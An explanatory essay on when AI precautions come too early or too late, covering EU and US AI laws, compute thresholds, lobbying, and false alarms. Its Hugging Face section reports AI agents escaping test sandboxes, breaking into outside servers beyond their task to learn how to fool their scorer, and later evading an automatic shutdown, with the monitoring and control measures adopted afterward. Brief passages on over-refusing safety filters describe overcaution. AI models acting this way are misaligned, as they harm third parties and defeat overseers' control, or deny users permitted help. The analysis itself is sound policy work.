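*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, sets out the positions on the Commission's proposal. SME United, which represents small businesses, argued that its members need standards and practical guidance before the duties apply. Telecommunications companies wanted a full year between the standards and the duties. CCIA Europe, whose members are technology companies, preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they can arrive before the standards are ready, which is how the original problem arose.

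Shortly before the Commission published its proposal, a coalition of civil society groups and trade unions called for an immediate halt to any attempt to reopen the Act. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and to several other changes, including a weaker duty to train staff in the use of AI. Because of the delay, if a flawed system rejects someone for a job in early 2027, that person won't have the protection the Act had promised from August 2026, although existing laws on discrimination and privacy still apply.

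Estimates of compliance costs vary too widely to settle the matter. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that a company would pay at most €10,000, but its staff have since said several costs could be higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* quotes a figure of €400,000, forty times the Commission's original maximum. All of these are forecasts made before any company had gone through the process with finished standards.

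The Commission's estimate of the delay's savings is more useful. It expected the new timetable to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million a year in administrative costs, or about 15 to 45 cents for each person in the EU. Softening the duty to train staff would save more, about €223 million. These sums are small for the EU economy, so the protection would not have to be worth much to justify keeping the original date. But the estimate leaves out the cost of redoing compliance work when a company's own method turns out not to meet the standard, and the products that companies hold back because they can't tell whether they are legal. The Commission made no separate impact assessment of the proposal because it considered the changes technical.

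On balance the delay was justified, because a duty that companies can't interpret protects people poorly and still costs money. But the delay was broader than necessary. Employers, for instance, will have to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and they don't need a technical standard to do that. Legislators could have kept such duties on schedule and postponed only those that depended on the missing standards.

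Like Europe, Colorado ran into trouble after passing an AI law on the understanding that someone would fix the details in time. The state's AI Act of 2024, the first broad American law on high-risk AI, required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions about jobs, loans or housing did not discriminate. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026.

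### Rules for general-purpose models

Critics said the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models were also premature. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both these duties and those for high-risk systems. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed the delay for high-risk systems.

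The 2026 amendment left the duties for general-purpose models in place, as the law firm Steptoe points out. These duties were easier to retain partly because companies had a code of practice to follow. Independent experts drew it up, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The duties also apply to only a small number of developers, most of whom already tested their models for dangerous abilities.

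The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems, as OpenAI's did in July.

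The two-year pause would have delayed these duties until August 2027, leaving the Commission without such powers in December 2026. The danger that critics had called speculative arrived within about a year of their letter, which counts strongly against the charge that these rules came too early.

It doesn't show that the rules are well aimed. The duties had applied for almost a year by July 2026 and did not prevent the intrusion, though developers could not yet be fined for ignoring them. Some lawyers also argue that the Act exempts research, and therefore the testing of unreleased models, and the agents escaped during such a test. If they are right, the Act doesn't regulate models until they are sold, though they can do damage before then.

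### Rules triggered by training compute

Legislators who want to regulate only the most dangerous models need a way to identify them, and several have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings the extra duties on testing and incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

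A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the words and word fragments a model learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the EU threshold and well below the American one.

Compute has practical advantages over other measures. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The number is also easy to calculate and hard to dispute. A high threshold exempts universities and startups, which can't afford such large training runs. When legislators chose these numbers, models trained with more compute had generally been more capable. In 2023, the EU's threshold covered few models besides GPT-4 and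 its closest rivals, and no model then known reached the American one.

The measure has become less accurate because more and more models cross the threshold as chips improve and companies spend more. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted over 30 models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 operations. Most of them were no longer close to the most capable, so the threshold was producing false positives.

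Developers also learned to get more from the same amount of compute, so a compute threshold can miss capable models. In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3 70B and said it performed about as well as the 405-billion-parameter model from five months before. By the same rule of thumb, its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, and in January 2025 turned it into R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model in mathematics. Models like R1 owe much of their ability to the long calculations they do while answering a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

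The AI Act allows for some of this. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. The European threshold is therefore a first filter that officials can correct, provided they notice the models it misses.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, relied on the number more heavily. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe.

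Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. He was describing false negatives and false positives. The Llama and DeepSeek models soon showed that compute was a poor guide to ability.

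His first objection is a weak reason for having no rule. A law that covers some dangerous models and misses others still does some good, and legislators could have extended it to smaller models as evidence came in. Newsom himself wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His second objection is stronger, because a threshold that covers the wrong models does more damage when it triggers heavy duties.

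A year later he signed a successor, SB 53, that kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. Its duties are much lighter, and most apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but they don't need an outside audit or a means of shutting the model down. The burden on a company covered by mistake is now mostly paperwork. SB 53 also requires a state agency to recommend every year, starting in 2027, whether to change the law's definition of covered models.

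## Lost credibility, political backlash and rules that are hard to undo

A precaution can make later precautions harder to adopt. People may stop listening to those whose warnings came to nothing, and an industry that has organised against one law can use the same organisation against the next. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director when it withheld GPT-2, raised similar concerns in a 2024 essay. By then he was at Anthropic and had become much warier of basing policy on predictions.

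### Clark's second thoughts about GPT-2

Clark still expected the harms that he and others had forecast to arrive eventually, but he thought forecasters had a poor record of judging the timing, extent and severity of harms. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes him calling this "a big problem" for anyone who defends a policy today by pointing to dangers that are still imaginary. Willison notes that by then a model like GPT-2 cost about $20 to train.

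Clark also argued that "policy is a ratchet". Governments rarely give powers back, so the powers they receive today are the least they will have in future. His example was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he believed had discouraged the building of reactors.

Clark's third argument was that people who think humanity's survival is at stake can justify almost any measure, and may not notice how unpopular it is or how much resistance it will provoke. He warned that mobilizing people to save the future also mobilizes opponents who will fight for their rights in the present. He had in mind proposals to license AI developers, restrict openly published models and halt AI development worldwide.

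He stood by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Monitoring is useful whether the danger turns out to be near, distant or imaginary, and it gives both sides facts to argue from.

Two issues later, in *Import AI 377*, Clark described himself as unsure about policy and said he was partly reacting against people who make overconfident statements about things they haven't thought hard about.

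### What tornado warnings show about false alarms

Researchers have studied the effect of false alarms most closely in tornado warnings. The US National Weather Service issues these warnings to the public, and it is soon clear whether a tornado has formed. About three in four warnings are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether tornadoes do more harm in places that have had more false alarms. They analyzed US tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 using a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Their main measure was the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. When an area's ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical difference between an area and the average), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14%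 to 32% higher.

That study counted casualties and did not observe whether people ignored warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed about 800 people within a month of severe weather and asked what they had done. By their estimates, a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. Yet nearly 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result, since most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no such effect.

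*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, also found no cry-wolf effect. It used four surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they had acted on a warning, and people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. But about 30% of the participants lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false, which suggests that many of these counties had received only a few warnings. A ratio based on so few warnings is a rough measure of residents' experience, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

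The evidence is therefore mixed, but the possible effect is too large to ignore. If Simmons and Sutter are right, it was big enough to cancel the benefit of warning more readily. They concluded that the Weather Service could not have reduced casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. Under Nesse's smoke-detector calculation, which treats each alarm as a separate event, the Weather Service should have issued more warnings.

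These numbers don't carry over to AI. The Weather Service repeatedly warns the same households about the same danger, and they soon learn whether it was right. Warnings about AI come from rival companies and researchers, concern many dangers, and may remain in dispute for years. A false alarm about machine-written propaganda in 2019 need not make anyone doubt a warning about hacking in 2026. But the legislators, journalists and security experts who follow these warnings are a small group, and they are more likely than the general public to remember who was wrong before.

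### The campaign against state AI laws

Opposition to AI regulation was already organised when Clark wrote his essay. In March 2024 Adam Thierer (2024) of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified at a US House committee hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". He proposed a moratorium on new AI regulation the same year, according to the institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*.

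California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, drew much wider opposition that summer. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that opponents called it the product of "alarmist fantasies" and warned that it would hamstring American competitiveness. According to Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed*, lobbying on both sides was so intense that Governor Newsom thought the bill had "created its own weather system". After he vetoed it, a critic of the bill complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that some of its supporters now seemed to be threatening "a kind of revenge arc".

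The moratorium reached Congress in 2025. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argued that startups could not afford to comply with different rules in every state. Legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills across the country in three months, compared with 743 in all of 2024. He wanted Congress to copy its approach to the internet in the 1990s, when it did not try to solve every hypothetical problem in advance. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

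The AI industry then turned to elections. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political funds that can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. It had about $100 million, much of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Some months later a rival network, Public First, formed to support stronger safeguards, and Anthropic donated large sums to an associated nonprofit.

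The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in a June 2026 congressional primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to an opponent who had also campaigned on AI safety.

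After that, the industry mostly avoided spending on close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future entered three competitive races in November and lost all three, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*. Gage warns that it is hard to tell how much AI affected any one result, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. Among the candidates Public First supported, Democrats did well and Republicans mostly did badly.

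Attempts to override state AI laws continued in Washington. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested each one since December 2025. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years instead of ten. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI".

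### Did safety proposals cause the backlash?

There is some evidence that they did. When Leading the Future began, its leaders called it a "counterforce" to "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million...*). That sounds much like the second army in Clark's essay. The network also chose a safety law's author as its main target.

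But the cryptocurrency industry had already built almost the same organisation, though no one had warned that cryptocurrency might end the world. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, helping friendly candidates from both parties and attacking critics such as Senator Sherrod Brown, who lost his seat. Andreessen Horowitz was among the PAC's largest donors. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, was also Fairshake's spokesman. Investors who had just seen this work had good reason to try it again for AI.

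The industry's demands also went far beyond safety laws. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, explain that the provision would have covered cities and counties as well as states. The 900 bills Thierer counted dealt with all kinds of AI, and one of his main examples of overregulation was Colorado's AI discrimination law, which had nothing to do with catastrophes. A company that dislikes having fifty sets of state rules would want Congress to override them even if no legislator had ever raised the risk of human extinction.

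SB 1047 supports the same conclusion. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* argues that companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta had already promised governments to test their models for dangerous abilities, and that the bill would only have made those promises binding. The bill in fact required more, including outside audits and shutdown controls that the companies had not promised. Still, if overlap with the companies' own promises did not protect the bill, a milder proposal might have met much of the same resistance.

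Business interests would probably have produced a campaign against state AI laws anyway, but early safety proposals gave it an enemy to name and some of its targets. Colorado's law is the clearest example of a premature rule helping its opponents. Governor Polis asked Congress to override state laws like it and then endorsed a moratorium, according to Thierer's later testimony, *AI at a Crossroads*. His support was especially useful to the campaign because he was a Democrat who had signed such a law himself.

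Clark's warning that strict AI policy would be unpopular has held up less well. Gage reports that in an NBC exit poll in November 2026, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure doesn't show which side they favoured, but voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. By September, members of Congress had become more willing to regulate how companies develop AI, McDaniel (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*.

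The public does not necessarily now support the proposals that worried Clark. Observers who spoke to Sledge attributed much of the anger to data centres and the threat to jobs, and someone who objects to a nearby data centre may have no opinion on licensing AI developers. But the poll gives no sign that early warnings like the one about GPT-2 made Americans complacent.

### How permanent the rules have been

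AI rules have so far been easier to undo than Clark expected. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI after less than 15 months, Italy lifted its ban on ChatGPT in four weeks, and both the EU and Colorado postponed major duties before they took effect. Companies can reverse decisions even faster. About a day after launch, Anthropic stopped keeping Fable 5's limits on AI research secret.

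However, these rules were unusually easy to change. A president can revoke an executive order, and no inspector's job depends on a duty that has never applied. Clark's example was a regulator that had operated for decades. No AI regulator is that old, so the record since 2023 can't show whether one would give up its powers. Some precautions do outlast the evidence for them, as the long American restriction on irradiated food did.

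Limits on regulation can be just as hard to undo. The House's ten-year moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules until about 2035, however dangerous the technology became, unless Congress changed its mind. Its supporters were asking Congress for a long commitment based on a forecast, and Clark had criticised AI safety advocates for doing the same. The three-year limit in the 2026 draft reduces that risk.

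### Precautions as costly signals

An early precaution can also gain its author credibility. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, apply the theory of costly signals to AI. They define these as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down. The study describes four ways to create such a price:

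- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment, for example to test every model, that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the outset, for example by building test facilities.
- **Instalment costs:** agreeing to keep paying in future, for example by letting outsiders verify AI systems year after year.
- **Reducible costs:** paying at first for something that may later earn the money back, such as research that makes models easier to interpret.

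An invented example shows why the cost of a delay matters. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $50 million to any AI company. Delaying a model costs a cautious company $30 million, because it uses the time for tests it wanted to run anyway. The same delay costs $70 million for a company that only pretends to be cautious, because it gets nothing from the tests. Only the cautious company gains by waiting, so outsiders can tell the two apart by whether they delay. If the delay cost each company $10 million, both would wait and outsiders couldn't tell which was cautious.

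By this standard, withholding GPT-2 was a weak signal. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, and the decision brought it a lot of attention. Anthropic gave up far more when it kept Claude back in 2022 and let a rival launch the first widely used chatbot. Its pause on new releases in November 2026 is harder to judge, because its shares rose after the announcement. If investors expected the pause to recover its cost, it is weak evidence of Anthropic's sincerity.

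The company sending the signal must also be the one that gives something up. When a safety filter rejects a biologist's harmless question, the biologist bears most of the loss, so a high rate of false positives is poor evidence that the company takes danger seriously. A company gives up little by making a voluntary promise, and the promise is even weaker evidence if the company then opposes a law that would enforce it.

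Imbrie and colleagues warn that signals are often noisy, that officials may misread them if they don't understand the technology, and that the sender sometimes loses more than it intended. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it gave up sales and paid for defenders to use the model, but Schneier still called the project a PR move.

Even a signal that everyone reads correctly shows only that the sender believes in the danger. That answers people who suspect a company of hype, but not Clark, who never doubted that OpenAI had been sincere about GPT-2. He complained that sincere people are bad at predicting when a harm will arrive and how severe it will be. Hardly anyone doubts that the Weather Service is sincere about tornadoes, yet its false alarms may still have led to deaths.

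## Precautions that came too late, for comparison

GPT-2, Llama 2's refusals, Fable 5's biology filter and Italy's ban on ChatGPT are well known because they had drawbacks or drew complaints, so a list of such cases makes caution look wasteful. Suppose AI developers face 100 possible dangers, of which 10 are real, and nobody can tell which. If they guard against all 100, a critic can list 90 needless precautions. If they guard against none, another critic can list 10 disasters. Both lists are accurate, but neither critic has shown that the developers chose wrongly, because each list leaves out the drawbacks of the other policy.

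Anyone judging early precautions therefore also needs to look at false negatives, where precautions came too late. In two such cases from 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, and US states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. These cases, too, are well known because of what followed, so they can't show how often waiting goes wrong. But we can ask the same questions about knowledge, cost and reversibility as we did for the swine flu campaign, and we also have to ask what an earlier measure would have prevented.

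### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent (a model that can run programs and take many steps on its own) is given a piece of software with a known flaw and has to produce a working exploit. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

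The sandboxes failed, and between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack two days later.

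OpenAI invited researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored the test.

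Most of these agents already had the answers they needed but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Some agents refused to take part, while others noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

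The damage was limited partly because the agents had a narrow goal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents with the same access but a different goal could have done much more harm.

### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating with one another, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI found signs of an intruder with administrator-level control of that service. Staff closed the known gaps and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new message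 board the next day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that, in hindsight, some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. It says the people handling the July outage did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant.

The June decision may look worse in hindsight than it was. Security teams get many alerts, and we can't say whether the staff were careless without knowing how many similar alerts had been false alarms. The decision to restart in July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI had evidence that one of its systems had been under hostile control. Nearly all the evidence about these warnings comes from OpenAI. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response.

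### Would the safeguards have been cheap beforehand?

Besides pausing some of its training, OpenAI adopted three main measures:

- **Monitoring.** Automated systems now read the agents' reasoning and actions in all training and testing that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. They page staff when they find something dangerous.
- **No live internet.** In October OpenAI stopped letting its most capable models use the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers to find weaknesses.
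- **A faster stop.** A central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The least disruptive precaution would have been to wait a few weeks before restarting the tests in July. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so the delay would not have hurt customers.

Better instructions would also have taken little effort to add. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they had ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI had left these out to learn what the models could do without restraints, so adding them might have made the test less informative.

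Monitoring costs more: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts it at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. A spokesperson said that customers would not pay for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs but not the July tests. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in their investigation. At 20%, that sum would have covered monitoring for $2 million worth of testing. The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents and may have cost more than that, but the investigation was only a small part of what the incident cost OpenAI.

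OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone can stop the run. On 20 September, another research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI designed Control Room to stop a model's output even if Control Room itself fails.

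Taking all frontier training offline is the most demanding of these measures, because models that need to learn to use the web must practise on a substitute, which OpenAI had to build. Before July, many people would have called such a rule excessive. It might have stopped the models from picking up bad habits in training, but it would not have secured the July tests, which OpenAI already meant to run offline. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents.

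Acting late also made OpenAI's response broader. Right after the incident, it stopped running its most capable models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then had to decide case by case what could resume, and in mid-August a significant number of projects were still waiting. OpenAI says the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that waits too long may end up with the kind of blanket restriction that critics associate with acting too early.

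### Young and vulnerable ChatGPT users

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. The suits mainly concern ChatGPT's effect on its users, though they also touch on hacking, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) shows. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

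The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks. They also accuse it of coaching people, including teenagers, to harm themselves. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits rely on state consumer protection laws, and that the same approach has already won $942 million from Meta. The states have not yet proved their allegations against OpenAI.

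The order in which the safeguards arrived is easier to establish:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | Italy's privacy authority orders OpenAI to ask users' ages and plan proper age checks |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made ChatGPT flatter users too much |
| August 2025 | OpenAI adds reminders to take breaks; the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sue the company |
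| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter limits and parental controls |
| October 2026 | Eight states sue; OpenAI announces more protections for teenagers sixteen days later |

In its reply to the states, OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It said no system could be perfect, pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and asked for industry-wide rules.

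The table supports part of that reply, since several protections were in place before the states sued. But ChatGPT had been public for almost three years before it had parental controls. The possible danger to children was already known, because the Italian regulator had raised the question of age in 2023. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering update in 2025, it acknowledged that such behaviour could raise mental health concerns. Italy's ban may have been a clumsy early precaution, but one of its conditions concerned a protection that arrived late.

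It is much harder to say what earlier safeguards would have prevented. Parental controls work only if a parent sets them up, and they don't help an adult with delusions. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will harm themselves whether or not they talk to a chatbot. Even when a saved conversation proves what ChatGPT told someone, we can't tell from it what that person would have done otherwise.

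Some of these safeguards would have inconvenienced users very little in 2023. A break reminder takes a second to dismiss, and parental controls don't affect adults who live alone. Age checks are a bigger burden, because they require personal information and will sometimes treat an adult as a child. Stricter refusals could also do harm. Refusing every conversation about suicide would turn away people looking for help, and a novelist or a worried friend may use the same words as someone in danger. OpenAI could have reversed any of these measures within days if they had proved unnecessary.

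### How the costs compare

The known damage at Hugging Face was smaller than the harm from the swine flu campaign, an early precaution linked to several deaths, so acting late is not always worse than acting early. But if even a few of the deaths described in the suits against OpenAI were avoidable, they matter far more than nine months without the full GPT-2. The same comparison doesn't work for Fable 5's biology filter, because Anthropic built it to prevent a much larger disaster that might not have happened even without the filter.

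The intrusion was unusually easy to document because the agents left behind tens of thousands of messages and Hugging Face could examine its own servers. By contrast, when a safety filter sends a biologist's question to a weaker model, usually nobody records what the biologist lost. The harm to ChatGPT's users is partly documented. Individual cases reach the courts, but the total is unknown, and court records leave out people whom the chatbot helped through a crisis, since they have no reason to sue.

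Even hacking can stay hidden for months. TechSpot reports that in June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, and that the authorities learned of it only in September. The true number of false negatives may therefore be higher than the known number.

Companies and governments could reverse most early AI precautions quickly, but the damage done before a late precaution is in place can be permanent. A safeguard added after someone has died can't undo the death. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords and rebuild its servers, but it can't be sure of getting back every copy of its private data.

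None of this shows whether AI companies are too cautious or not cautious enough overall. To find out, we would need to know how often a company had a similar warning, carried on and suffered no harm. Companies rarely publish such cases, and outsiders have no way to count them.

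## The argument that being too early costs less than being too late

Nobody can count how often AI companies are too cautious or not cautious enough, but we can still compare how bad each mistake would be. According to the asymmetric-risk argument, acting too late could be so much worse than acting too early that we should accept many precautions that turn out to be needless.

Sarma and colleagues give a strong version of this argument in their RAND study. If AI able to do most economically valuable work arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments might respond chaotically. If governments prepare in the 2020s but this kind of AI doesn't arrive until 2050, they will have paid too early for technical experts, tests of AI systems and ways of monitoring progress. But all of these would be useful anyway.

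The argument works well for these purchases because they are fairly cheap and keep their value, but less well for measures that restrict what people can do. Sarma and colleagues also point out that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, and that people can defend every additional safety measure by "gesturing at catastrophic tail risks", meaning unlikely but extreme outcomes. The size of a possible disaster, taken alone, supports the hundredth precaution as strongly as the first, so deciding where to stop requires knowing how much of the risk each precaution removes.

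### The argument as arithmetic

Acting now is worthwhile if

p × e × L > C

Here p is the chance of the catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause. The share of the risk that we remove by acting now instead of later is e, and C is the extra cost of acting now. Suppose the chance is 1%, the loss is $100 trillion (roughly a year's output of the world economy) and acting now removes 5% of the risk:

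0.01 × 0.05 × $100 trillion = $50 billion

The precaution is worth having if it costs less than $50 billion, although it will prevent a catastrophe only once in 2,000 cases.

Both e and C measure the difference between acting now and acting later. If a safeguard would remove 30% of the risk when adopted today and 28% when adopted in two years, then e is 2%. Using 30% would make early action look 15 times as valuable as it is. Similarly, a company that will have to build a monitoring system anyway should count only the cost of having it sooner.

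The next table keeps the 1% chance of catastrophe and changes only e.

| Share of the risk removed by acting now | Most that acting now is worth, if the loss is $100 trillion | Loss needed to justify spending $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 billion | $100 trillion |
| 0.5% | $5 billion | $1 quadrillion |
| 0.05% | $500 million | $10 quadrillion |
| 0% | nothing | no loss is large enough |

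In most cases where precautions had real downsides, critics could accept the highest estimate of the danger and still object to the precaution. Someone who thought machine-written propaganda would ruin democracy could still doubt that withholding GPT-2 helped, since several groups were already building similar models. Llama 2's refusal to help people win at checkers removed no risk. The dispute over Fable 5's first biology filter, which guarded against a terrible danger, was about how much protection Anthropic gained by blocking questions about what a protein is. Companies that complained about the EU's high-risk duties mostly objected to the cost of complying with rules that had no accompanying standards.

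The same cost comparison supports the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face intrusion. The monitoring is expensive, but OpenAI says it would have triggered an alert before the break-in.

### When a rival will go ahead anyway

Competition can reduce e to zero. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals racing to deploy an AI system that surpasses people at all kinds of mental work. Whoever deploys first wins nearly everything if the system is safe. If it isn't, the catastrophe hurts both equally.

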